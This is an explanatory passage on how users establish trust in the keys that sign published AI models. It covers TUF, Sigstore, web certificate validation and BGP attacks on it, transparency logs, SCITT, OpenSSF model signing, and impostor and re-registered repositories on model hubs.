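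TUF pins a root, uses it to authorise other keys, and uses those keys to publish hashes that can change over time. Larkfield could withdraw version 1 of its model by leaving it off the next list. Each list's version number stops a mirror from passing off an older list as current to a client that has already seen a newer one.

If an attacker steals fewer root keys than the threshold, the owner signs a new root that omits the stolen keys. If the attacker reaches the threshold, safe recovery is nearly impossible, according to the specification. *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction* (Xu, 2023) describes such a case for a carmaker. Thieves use stolen root keys to sign a false version 4 of the root, and the cars accept it and install malicious software. When the carmaker publishes its own version 4, the cars ignore it because they already have a version 4. They also reject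 the carmaker's version 5 because it lacks signatures from the keys in the thieves' version 4. The carmaker would have to recall millions of vehicles.

Xu proposed wiping the stored roots and starting again from version 1. Cappos replied that every key in version 1 would then have to stay trustworthy forever, although keys that seemed sound have often turned out to be weak or exposed. Anyone who could forge signatures from enough of those first keys to meet the signing threshold could take over every car that performed the reset, even if the carmaker had replaced its keys many times since. Cappos had not heard of anyone stealing a threshold of root keys. He wrote that most organisations have about five root keys, require signatures from two or three, and use them about every six months, mainly to check that nobody has lost one.

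### How Sigstore made its root

Sigstore, the open-source signing service, runs a certificate authority and a public log. Anyone who checks a Sigstore signature needs the right keys for both, which Sigstore distributes with TUF. *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), a notice from the open-source software foundation CNCF, described how five keyholders would create the root. On a live video stream, each would generate a key on a hardware token and publish the public half, and then all five would sign the first root file. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* invited the audience to check the signatures and to spread copies of the file and its digest as widely as they could. Any later change would need approval from at least three of the five keyholders. The project planned to replace the keyholders gradually, with an average term of about a year and a half.

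The figure of 0.0012 for such a rule assumes that the five keys fail independently. Two of the first five keyholders worked at the software company Red Hat. Suppose, as a worst case, that anyone who could steal one of their keys could steal both. An attacker would then need that pair and at least one of the other three keys, or all three of the others:

0.05 × (1 − 0.95³) + 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073

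This is about six times the figure for independent keys, and no better than a two-of-three rule with independent keys. If one company held three of the five keys, a single break-in there could be enough, and the probability would return to 0.05. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the five as coming from varying companies and academic institutions. This is the right precaution, but it works only if no single organisation has access to several keys.

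Shared software is harder to avoid. Sigstore's keyholder manual specifies the same brand of token, the YubiKey, and the same signing program for everyone. If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in either one exposes all five keys, the attacker's chance of success becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 0.011, nearly ten times the original 0.0012. Adding more keyholders with the same equipment could never bring it below 0.01. In his reply to Xu, Cappos cites a precedent, faulty code in the Linux distribution Debian that generated weak keys. Shared equipment also increases the risk of loss, since a fault could disable every token of one model at once.

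The keyholders are also supposed to check that each proposed change is sensible before they sign. A malicious change disguised well enough to fool one of them might well fool three. Premise 3 would still hold, because only the keyholders would have used their keys, but the new root would be bad.

### How the root reaches users

Sigstore's *cosign initialize*, a manual page for its command-line tool cosign, explains that each release of the tool contains the root that was current at the time, and that cosign fetches later versions from a server. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* describes a file that holds everything needed to check signatures, so that the project can change its keys without users having to install a new cosign. The same channel also carries the log's address. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* warns users not to write that address permanently into their systems, because the project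 will retire the current log and open another. Petrov (2026), who set up a private copy of the service, chose TUF because copying such files to every machine by hand was inconvenient, especially with later key and address changes to plan for.

Updating can fail even when every signature is valid. When Sigstore moved its root to a newer version of the TUF specification, it warned that versions of cosign from before August 2023 could not load the new root. A hospital that had frozen its tools for stability would have had to download a new cosign, and so rely again on whoever supplies the program.

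That supplier matters because TUF does not address the first download. Its specification lists this as a non-goal and requires each client to ship with a trusted root. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, the project signs cosign releases with a key that it distributes through TUF. This protects someone updating a genuine copy of cosign, but someone downloading it for the first time would already need a trustworthy copy to check the download.

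Users can also give cosign a different root, from a file or a web address. Organisations need this option to run their own signing services, as Sigstore's *Bring-your-own sTUF with TUF* explains, but an impostor can exploit it. Suppose the Larkfield-AI page tells newcomers to set up cosign with a command that includes the address of the impostor's root. Cosign will then fetch the keys of the impostor's certificate authority and log, and report that the doctored model has a valid signature. If the hospital later gets Larkfield's genuine model, signed through the public Sigstore service, the check will fail. Updating will not fix this, because cosign will accept only new roots that enough of the impostor's keys have signed. Someone at the hospital has to notice the problem and replace the root by hand.

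To avoid this, the hospital can ignore setup commands on model pages and install cosign from its Linux distribution, if the distribution offers it, because the hospital's computers already have the distribution's keys. It can also compare the digest of Sigstore's first root file with the copies that the ceremony's audience made in 2021. An attacker who can alter a web page would have much more trouble changing copies that strangers saved years ago.

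## Registering a key with an authority or a public log

The hospital can pin Larkfield's key only after it has received the right one. Instead of telephoning every supplier, it can rely on a registrar, a person or organisation that ties keys to names for people who don't know the keys' owners. Premise 2, that the first key is the expected party's, then depends on what the registrar checked before accepting the key. A few registrars look at a passport, but those that certify most websites and software check only that the applicant can edit a website or log in to an account.

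### How a website gets its certificate

Let's Encrypt, the world's largest web certificate authority, issues certificates through ACME, a protocol that lets two computers do the whole exchange without human help. Suppose Larkfield wants a certificate for its domain, larkfield.example:

1. Larkfield's server opens an account with the authority by sending it a new public key. The authority accepts this account key without asking who the applicant is.
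2. The server asks for a certificate for larkfield.example, and the authority replies with a random string.
3. The server publishes a file at a fixed address on the website. The file contains the random string and a digest of the account key.
4. The authority looks up the domain in the internet's directory of names, connects to the address it finds there, and fetches the file over an unencrypted connection.
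5. If the contents are right, the server sends the public key that it wants certified, and the authority signs a certificate that links this key to larkfield.example.

Some applicants add an entry to the domain's directory record instead of publishing a file. Either way, the authority learns that the holder of the account key could control what it found at larkfield.example at that moment, but it learns nothing about the company called Larkfield. An impostor who has bought larkfield-ai.example can pass the same check without cheating, so the certificate does not help establish premise 1.

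The check also depends on what the authority accepts as proof of control. Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues report in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* that one authority, WoSign, accepted applicants who controlled any port on a server, including high-numbered ports that ordinary users can often open. Other authorities emailed confirmation requests to addresses that belonged to a domain's ordinary users rather than its administrators. The paper cites a count of 135 commercial authorities, and an attacker could pick the one with the weakest check.

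### Diverting the authority's check

An attacker can also defeat a careful authority by interfering with step 4. The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach. Nobody signs these messages, so someone who controls a network can claim Larkfield's addresses, apply for a certificate for larkfield.example, and receive the authority's request on their own server. That server returns the right file, and the authority certifies the attacker's key despite following its own rules.

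In 2018 Birge-Lee and colleagues reported testing this attack on the real internet, using their own domain and addresses to avoid affecting anyone else. They obtained certificates from all five of the largest authorities. Several authorities signed within seconds of the check, so the diversion need not last long. An attacker can claim a narrower block of addresses than the victim's, which attracts traffic from almost everywhere because routers prefer the more specific route. An attacker can also claim a block of the same size, which attracts traffic from only part of the internet, so it is harder to notice. In a sample of 1.8 million certificates, 72% of the domains were open to the narrower claim, which almost any network could make. A same-size claim would have worked from 70% of networks on average.

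Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, date the first known criminal uses to 2022, when thieves took cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars. They also explain that the authority can't simply encrypt the connection in step 4, because the check is what first establishes trust and so has to run over a channel that no earlier key protects.

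Authorities have responded by repeating the check from several places. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* gives the example of an attacker who diverts traffic in part of the internet. An authority that checks from a single point inside that part issues the certificate to the attacker. If it also checks from two points outside, both of those requests reach the genuine server, which does not have the right file, and the authority refuses to issue the certificate. The notaries of Perspectives compared keys in a similar way, but every client had to consult them, whereas here the authority makes the comparison once for everybody.

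Cimaszewski and colleagues measured how much this helps. They defined a domain's resilience as the share of the internet's networks from which a same-size claim would fail to produce a false certificate. Using four months of Let's Encrypt's logs, about a million certificates and 31 billion directory lookups, they simulated attacks on the authority's existing setup and on some 11,000 alternatives:

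| How the authority checks | Resilience of the median domain |
|---|---|
| From one location | 76% |
| From Let's Encrypt's existing locations | 88.6% |
| From one more location at the same cloud provider | 93.2% |
| From the existing locations, all of which must agree | 96.5% |
| From two more locations at other cloud providers, all of which must agree | 99.3% |

Requiring every location to agree costs nothing in equipment, but a single faulty connection can then block an honest applicant.

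The directory lookup was a large part of the problem. An attacker who diverts traffic to the domain's name servers can send the authority to a false address, and counting those servers gave attackers five times as many address blocks worth attacking. Signed directory entries at every step would have prevented this, but only 5.6% of domains had them. Signed records of which network owns which addresses helped more, raising resilience by about 15 percentage points even though many networks had not adopted them.

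The attacks were simulated, and the team left out claims to narrower blocks because 89.5% of the relevant blocks were either too small to narrow further or had signed ownership records. Checking from several places also doesn't help when the attacker sits next to the server or has taken over the domain's directory account, because every location then fetches the same false file.

The method is now compulsory for publicly trusted web certificates. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, put it to a ballot in August 2024. According to the Swiss authority SwissSign, certificate authorities had to check from at least two remote locations, 500 kilometres or more apart, from 15 September 2025. The minimum rose to three in March 2026 and reaches five by December. Another authority, SSL.com, says in *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration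 (MPIC) Arrives* that it introduced the checks with only partial enforcement in March 2025, and in September 2025 began refusing certificates when the locations disagreed.

### Acquaintances as registrars

OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing email and files, lets users certify one another's keys. Alice meets Bob, looks at his passport, compares his key's fingerprint with the one on her screen, and signs a statement that the key is his. Anyone who has Alice's key and trusts her to be careful can then accept Bob's. Users call this network the web of trust. Under the classic rule of GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program, a user accepts a key if she signed it herself, or if it was signed by one person she fully trusts or three people she partly trusts. The chain of signatures can have at most five steps.

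Alice's check can be more thorough than an authority's, since an authority that uses ACME never sees a passport. But she can also be careless, and a stranger usually can't tell from her signature how carefully she checked. Suppose a partly trusted signer has a 10% chance of certifying a false key. If three such signers err independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If they all relied on the same forged passport, it may be close to 10%. An impostor can also create 1,000 keys and use them to sign each other, so signatures count only if they are on a path that starts with someone the user already trusts.

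*Empirical Analysis of Public Key Infrastructures and Investigation of Improvements* (Holz, 2014) mapped the communities in this web to social relationships to find out which users it is particularly useful for. Geography and profession matter because people sign the keys of people they meet. The method suits groups such as the volunteer maintainers of the Debian operating system, who know one another and go to the same conferences. A hospital whose staff have never exchanged keys with anyone near Larkfield has no chain of signatures to follow.

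### A certificate for whoever logs in

Sigstore's certificate authority checks a developer's login, so the developer has no long-term private key to store, lose or replace. This makes signing practical for people who would not otherwise bother. In *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service*, Muscariello, Pandey and Polic (2025) chose Sigstore as the optional signing layer for a directory of AI agents so that casual publishers would not have to manage keys.

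Suppose an engineer at Larkfield signs a model with Sigstore's tool, cosign:

1. The engineer logs in to an account at an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider returns a login token, a short-lived signed statement naming the account.
2. Cosign generates a temporary key pair.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, with a signature that proves it holds the private key.
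4. The authority checks that the token comes from a provider it recognises, is still valid and was meant for Sigstore. It then issues a certificate that links the temporary key to the account and names the provider. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
5. Cosign hashes the model and signs the digest with the temporary private key.
6. It sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log and gets back proof that the log contains them. The log or a separate service also supplies a signed time.
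7. Cosign discards the private key.

Months later, the hospital checks the model's signature with the public key in the certificate. It checks the certificate with the authority's key, which came with its copy of cosign. The certificate expired long ago, but the signed time shows that the engineer signed the model during those ten minutes. The hospital must also tell cosign which account and provider it expects.

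Temporary keys considerably strengthen premise 3, that only the right party has used the private key. If Larkfield signed one model a week and by mistake kept all 52 temporary keys, each would have been usable for ten minutes, or less than nine hours a year in total, while a conventional signing key is usable all year. But a thief who takes over the account can log in and get a new certificate at any time. In practice, the premise becomes that only the right party has used the account, which depends on the provider's passwords, login codes and recovery procedure. If the provider sends password resets to a mailbox at larkfield.example, anyone who can divert that domain's mail may be able to take over the account.

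Premise 2 changes in a similar way. Sigstore's authority verifies the login provider's statement of who logged in, and the provider typically gave the account name to the first person who asked for it. Someone who opens larkfield.models at a free email service gets a valid certificate for that address. Large software projects often skip the human login and have their automated build system sign. The certificate then names a specific build script in a code repository, so trust in the signature depends on who may edit that script. In every case, the hospital needs to learn from another source that the account is Larkfield's. If it copies the account name from the impostor's Larkfield-AI page on the hub, cosign will accept the impostor's signature.

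The provider could issue a token for an account whose owner never logged in, and Sigstore's authority could issue a certificate without any token. Neither could easily do so in secret, because cosign by default also checks that the signature is in the public log.

### DigiNotar and the case for public logs

In July 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a certificate valid for all of Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it overlooked this one and did not warn the public. At the end of August, seven weeks after the intruder issued the certificate, a user in Iran reported a warning triggered by Chrome's built-in pins. By then browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, had checked with DigiNotar's servers whether the certificate was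 still valid. Investigators counted 531 false certificates. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's key, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Holz, who surveyed such incidents, judged that some of them had brought the web's certificate system close to failure.

Google knew that it had never asked DigiNotar for a certificate, but it had no way of seeing that one existed. The users in Iran received the certificate but had no way of knowing that it was false. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers designed in response to such cases, brings the two pieces of information together:

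1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits its contents to several logs.
2. Each log's operator replies with a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the promises to the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks promises from logs it recognises.
5. Site owners, or services working for them, search the new entries for certificates that name their domains.

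Chrome has required all newly issued certificates to be publicly logged since April 2018. Under this rule, browsers would have refused the certificate that DigiNotar's intruder issued for Google's domains unless it was logged. If it was, anyone at Google searching the logs for the company's domains would have found it after about a day, though some users might still have lost their passwords in that time.

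### Proofs from a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree prevents a log's operator from deleting an entry unnoticed, and lets a browser check for an entry without downloading the entire log. It does this by arranging hashes in layers. In a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, the operator hashes each entry to get h0 to h7. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together to get h01 = H(h0, h1), and likewise h23, h45 and h67. It combines these in the same way into h0123 and h4567, and hashes those two together to get the root, R8 = H(h0123, h4567). The operator signs the root and the number of entries.

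To prove that entry 7 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h6, h45 and h0123. The hospital, which has the entry itself, computes

h7 = H(entry 7)
h67 = H(h6, h7)
h4567 = H(h45, h67)
R8 = H(h0123, h4567)

and compares the result with the signed root. A different entry would give a different root, so a match means that the entry is there. Engineers call this an inclusion proof. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, print one of the same size, for the last entry in a log of eight. Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by a single hash. A billion entries fit in a tree with 30 layers below the root, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The proof then takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

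A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the hospital remembers R6, the root from when the log had six entries. R6 is H(h0123, h45). The operator now supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The hospital recomputes R6 from the first two, then computes H(h0123, H(h45, h67)) from all three and checks that it equals R8. If both match, the old entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered entry 2, h0123 would have changed and R6 would no longer match. These proofs also need about 30 hashes for a billion entries.

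### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass both tests by keeping two logs. It shows the hospital one with a false entry for Larkfield and shows Larkfield one without it. Each log has valid inclusion proofs and grows consistently. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation, and other engineers call it a split view. The hospital and Larkfield would discover the fraud if they compared roots, but they don't know each other.

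Witnesses make the comparison for the hospital and Larkfield. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw, asks the operator for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. An honest witness never signs roots from both branches of a split log. If there are n witnesses, and the hospital and Larkfield each accept a root only when at least k of them have signed it, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. Those members would have to sign both branches, so the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to split the log. With five witnesses, that means one dishonest witness if three signatures are required, or three if four are required.

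The rule works only if both Larkfield and the hospital apply it. If Larkfield accepts roots without witness signatures, the operator can give the hospital a witnessed log that contains the false entry and give Larkfield an unwitnessed log that omits it. Witnesses need only the roots and proofs, so their job takes little work, but they don't check whether entries are true and can't warn anyone about a false certificate. The hospital also needs the public keys of the log and the witnesses, which usually come with the software.

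### Who has to be watching

A log holds whatever its operator's rules allow into it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* gives the example of the public log for packages in the programming language Go. Users can detect whether anyone has replaced a published version of a package, but the log also records packages that attackers publish, with equally valid proofs. A false entry comes to light only if someone who knows the truth reads it and speaks up. How likely that is depends on Larkfield's position:

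| Larkfield's position | How a false entry appears in the log | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| It signs its models and watches the log | One signature more than Larkfield made | Larkfield |
| It signs its models but does not watch | The same | A user who happens to compare the log with Larkfield's list of releases |
| It has never signed, but owns a domain | The first certificate for that domain | Larkfield, if it watches a name that it has not yet used for signing |
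| It has never signed, and an impostor opens an account in its name | The first and only entries for that account | Nobody |

The party in the last row is the least protected. Google looks for false certificates by comparing the log entries with its own records of what it requested. If Larkfield has never registered anything, there are no genuine entries for a false one to contradict, and Larkfield has no reason to look. Even if it did look, it would have to guess the name on the false entry, because a search for "larkfield.example" doesn't find larkfield.models at a free email service.

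Domain names are easier to protect than model names because a domain has an owner before anyone certifies a key for it. The owner can start watching the log on the day of purchase, and can publish a directory record listing the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Honest authorities must check this record before issuing a certificate. No comparable register records who is entitled to call a model "Larkfield". A developer can better protect its model's name by signing something before its first important release, publishing the account name on its own website, and regularly searching the log for similar names.

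Watching also takes time. If a log's operator has 24 hours to add an entry and Larkfield checks every six hours, a false certificate may be in use for 30 hours before Larkfield sees it. Larkfield's monitoring doesn't protect a hospital that downloads and runs the model in the first hour. The hospital could wait two days after a release appears in the log before running the model, a delay that matters little for most purposes, but Larkfield must then have a way to warn it. Running cosign again will still succeed, because nobody can delete the false entry from an append-only log and its proofs remain valid even after everyone knows it is false. The hospital also needs to look for a warning on Larkfield's website or in a security bulletin.

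Commercial and free services now search the certificate logs for any domain that a customer names, which partly answers the earlier objection that nobody watches the logs for small organisations. Logs protect Google well, but they are a much weaker defence for a three-person laboratory with its first model, because the laboratory still has to know that such a service exists and recognise which certificates are genuine.

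### Registration in the SCITT architecture

Certificate Transparency handles one kind of signed statement, the web certificate. A working group of the IETF, the internet's technical standards body, has extended the approach to signed statements about any product in a supply chain, in a design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). A statement might cover what a program contains, how it performed in a test or whether its maker has withdrawn it. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943 (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It is a Proposed Standard, the first of the IETF's two levels of standard, which means it has passed public review and the IETF has approved it.

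The parts around it are less finished. In late November 2026 the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a page that tracks the group's documents, listed the programming interface as approved and with the editor, and one receipt format as due for a decision on 17 December. It also listed 39 related documents, mostly proposals from individuals. Many are about AI agents, and one is about releasing model weights. Anyone can submit such a proposal, so being listed does not mean that the IETF supports it.

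SCITT gives "registration" a technical meaning. The party that signs a statement is the issuer, and the organisation that runs the log is the transparency service. Birkholz and colleagues specify five steps:

1. A client, which may act for several issuers, identifies itself to the service.
2. The service checks the statement's signature and confirms that the issuer's key leads back to one of the trust anchors on the service's list.
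3. It applies its registration policy, a published set of conditions that statements must meet.
4. It adds the statement to its log.
5. It returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. This may come later, for example if the service processes statements in batches.

The issuer can sign a statement about the model's digest and send only that instead of the model, which may be several hundred gigabytes. The recipient can check the receipt offline, so a hospital with an isolated network could bring the receipt in on the same drive as the model.

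Registration in this sense records a statement from an issuer the service can already recognise. Step 2 works only if someone has already tied Larkfield's key to its name, through a certificate authority or a login such as Sigstore's. SCITT registration therefore depends on the key's first registration.

The policy can be strict or nearly empty. A service run for hospitals might admit only developers whose company registration it has checked, while another might accept every statement with a valid signature. Birkholz and colleagues allow both, but they require the service to record its policy and trust anchors in its own log, and to keep enough information for an auditor to repeat each check under the policy that applied at the time. An outsider can then find out what the service checked, which is rarely possible with an OpenPGP signature. A hospital still has to read the policy, because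 a receipt from the permissive service passes the same cryptographic test as one from the strict service. The architecture also lets a recipient check only the receipt and skip the issuer's signature. A hospital that did so would rely entirely on the service having checked Larkfield's key properly.

Birkholz and colleagues state that an issuer can register false statements, by mistake or on purpose. An issuer can also register only some of its statements, so they advise recipients to refuse any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. Issuers may contradict each other about the same product, and the recipient decides which to believe. An issuer can correct itself by registering a newer statement, but the old receipt remains valid. If Larkfield registers version 1 of its model in March and withdraws it in June, a hospital that has only the March receipt on a portable drive will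 not find out about the withdrawal.

The architecture requires logs that cannot show different histories to different people. It lets each type of log define how to prevent this and does not require witnesses. An issuer may register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts. If the hospital requires two receipts from unrelated services, a single dishonest operator cannot deceive it.

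A new service also has a first-key problem, since it has to check statements against a policy and trust anchors that are not yet in its log. Birkholz and colleagues give operators three ways to begin. An operator can configure the policy and anchors in advance, set them through a separate management channel that authenticates the operator, or let the service accept the first policy anyone submits, without registration checks. The third option is trust on first use by the registrar, and an attacker who submits that first policy chooses whose keys the service will recognise.

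## Signing the files of a published model

Even with a properly registered key, Larkfield needs a way to sign a published model, because the model is a folder rather than a single file. The folder holds the weights, usually split across several large files, along with settings, templates and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a way to sign the whole folder at once. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of its signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format that June.

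### From a folder to one signature

Larkfield signs a model in four steps:

1. The tool hashes every file in the folder.
2. It lists the file names and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with Larkfield's private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the certificate or key details in a separate file, called the bundle. Larkfield publishes the bundle next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.

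The hospital checks the signature on the manifest, hashes its own copy of each file and compares the digests. Suppose the folder contains files f₁ to f₂₀ and an attacker alters the template, f₇. Its digest no longer matches H(f₇) in the manifest. If the attacker edits the manifest to match, the signature check fails because Larkfield never signed the edited version.

CoSAI recommends a single signed manifest because separate signatures would give users many more files to fetch and check. Separate signatures would also let a dishonest mirror operator combine the weights of version 2 with a template from version 1, since each file would pass on its own. Hashing the files individually is still useful because a computer can hash several at once, and a user who needs only one of the formats in which a hub offers a model can check just those files. The tool can also hash portions of extremely large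 files separately. CoSAI prefers a detached bundle because storing the signature inside the model would require changes to every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing.

If Larkfield signed its model only at publication, the signature would cover any changes an insider had made since the end of training. CoSAI therefore suggests signing both when training ends and at publication.

### What the hospital needs before it can check

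OMS fixes how the manifest and signature are stored but leaves the choice of key to the publisher. Each choice requires the hospital to trust something different at the start:

| How Larkfield signs | What the hospital must already have | What passes if the hospital gets this wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | Larkfield's public key | Any model signed by whoever supplied the key |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate, from a source other than the download page | The same, with Larkfield's name written inside |
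| Certificate from an authority | The authority's key and the name to expect | Any model whose signer that authority has certified |
| Login-based certificate from Sigstore | Sigstore's keys, the signer's account name and the login provider | Any model signed from the named account |

Using a bare key requires the least software, but the hospital must take the most care because it has only the key to rely on. A login-based certificate replaces the key with an account name. People can read and remember the name and print it in a contract, but the hospital still has to find out which name is right.

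When the hospital verifies a model with an authority's certificate, it can easily forget to check the signer's name. Maruseac and Wickens's team give a sample command for this option that takes the authority's root certificate but no expected signer. This may be enough if the root certifies only one company's signing keys. But if it certifies keys for thousands of companies, the hospital must also check whose name is in the certificate, or it could accept a model signed by any of them.

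NVIDIA provides a certificate for checking the signatures on models in its catalogue, NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to install the OpenSSF tool, download the model and its signature from NGC, download NVIDIA's certificate, and run the check. It also advises them to compare the tool's hash with an expected value before installing it. But the certificate also comes from an NGC web address, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A new user would then see "Verification succeeded", while a customer using a certificate saved before the attack would see a failure. For new users, the procedure amounts to trust on first use, with the website's TLS certificate protecting the first download.

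NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Users check NGC signatures with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check traces this copy to NVIDIA. It does not establish that NVIDIA received the right weights from Meta, and the user relies on NVIDIA for that.

### Finding out whom to expect

Suppose Larkfield signs through Sigstore with the account release@larkfield.example and a Google login. The hospital runs a command that specifies the model folder, the bundle, the expected account and the login provider. The tool checks that the certificate comes from Sigstore's authority and names that account and provider. It then checks the signature and the files, and reports success.

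Suppose the hospital lands on the Larkfield-AI page instead. The impostor has uploaded a doctored model, signed it as release@larkfield-ai.example, and posted a verification command on the page for visitors to copy. When the hospital runs the command, the tool again reports success, because the certificate is genuine, the account matches, the signature is valid and every file has the right digest.

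| Where the hospital gets the expected signer | Larkfield's model | The impostor's model |
|---|---|---|
| From the page that offers the download | Passes | Passes |
| From Larkfield's own website or a contract | Passes | Fails |
| Nowhere; it looks for a "signed" label | Has the label | Has the label |

Premise 1 fails here because the hospital expected the wrong party. The other three premises hold for Larkfield-AI. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* accurately calls the name in its sample command the "claimed identity", because the tool confirms only that the signer matches the claim. The user has to decide whether the claim names the right party.

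CoSAI argues that if a producer signs all its models, nobody else can release a model and pass it off as that producer's. This is true only for people who know that the producer signs everything and which name it signs under. An impostor can publish a model without a signature, and a hospital that doesn't know Larkfield signs all its models may conclude that Larkfield doesn't sign them.

The hospital should therefore get the account name from a source independent of the download page. Larkfield could give the name on its website, in its contracts and in the paper that describes the model. If Larkfield keeps the same account for later releases, the hospital needs to look up the name only once, because it can then pin the name as it would pin a key.

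### Imitated and inherited names

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter on Hugging Face, a widely used model hub. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the repository imitated OpenAI's real Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. Fadilpašić's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reports that the malware stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and that the hub removed the repository and others linked to it. Before its removal, the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours (The Hacker News, 2026).

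HiddenLayer considered those figures almost certainly inflated, so they don't measure how many people the attackers harmed. Newcomers use such figures to choose a page, and attackers can easily fake them. If a user had known of a signing identity to expect from OpenAI, checking against it would have exposed the imitation. But if the attackers had signed their upload, it would have passed a check against a name copied from the same repository.

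In other cases the name is exactly right but its owner has changed. Programs fetch models from Hugging Face by names of the form Author/ModelName. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the name again, and it describes two ways this can happen. If Larkfield deletes its account, the hospital's download script stops working, which gives someone a reason to investigate. The change is harder to notice if a larger company buys Larkfield, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one. The hub redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so the hospital's script keeps working and nobody updates it. If an attacker then registers "Larkfield" and uploads a model under the old name, the redirection ends and the script fetches the attacker's file without interruption.

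Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In both catalogues they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own server, and deployed them. Each time they gained access to the computing environment that ran the model, though on Google's service this was a container with limited reach. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have deleted their accounts and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects containing names that could be registered again. They did not count how many criminals use the attack.

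A pinned file hash protects the hospital here, and so does a pinned key, because the new owner of the name does not have Larkfield's old private key. An account name protects it only if the new owner cannot inherit that account, so the choice of login provider matters. If the hospital expects release@larkfield.example, an attacker needs Larkfield's mailbox or domain. If it expects "the Hugging Face account Larkfield", and the hub is the login provider and identifies accounts by name alone, the attacker can get a valid certificate by registering the account again.

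### Which hubs sign models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, and it calls itself the first major hub to do so. Because NVIDIA both publishes the models and operates the hub, signing all of them is much easier than it would be on a hub with thousands of independent publishers.

Google's hub Kaggle has tried a method for that harder case. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as they always have, and the hub signs them in the background:

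1. The author logs in to the hub and uploads a model.
2. The hub acts as the login provider and vouches for the author's account.
3. It obtains a short-lived Sigstore certificate for that account, signs the model and stores the signature beside it.
4. It checks the signature and displays "signed" on the model's page.

Sigstore's log records each signature, and access rules determine which users may sign for an organisation. Authors don't have to learn anything new, which removes the most obvious obstacle to adoption. But the same hub then delivers the files, vouches for the account and performs the signing. A dishonest operator, or an intruder with the same powers, could sign an altered model in Larkfield's name. Larkfield could find the extra entry if it checked the public log, but the hospital's check would still pass. CoSAI's argument that signing protects users from a malicious distributor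 depends on the distributor being unable to produce the author's signature.

OpenSSF claims that with this system users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account. The signature ties the model to an account, but whether that account belongs to Meta depends on how the hub allocates names and which organisations it has verified.

OpenSSF writes that it has integrated OMS into Kaggle, but it also calls that work an experiment and a prototype. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, describes NGC and Kaggle as "actively adopting" it. The evidence of routine signing is therefore weaker for Kaggle than for NVIDIA. Sigstore's announcement of the tool says the software makes integration with Hugging Face possible. In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* still gave NVIDIA as its example of a publisher that signs its models.

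Measurements of how many models are signed predate the OMS format. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with two registries for ordinary software, Maven and PyPI, and one for packaged applications, DockerHub. Unlike earlier surveys, it examined the quality of signatures as well as their number. It appeared more than a year before OMS, so it gives a baseline for signing on Hugging Face but cannot show how many publishers have adopted the format.

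### Whether serving software checks

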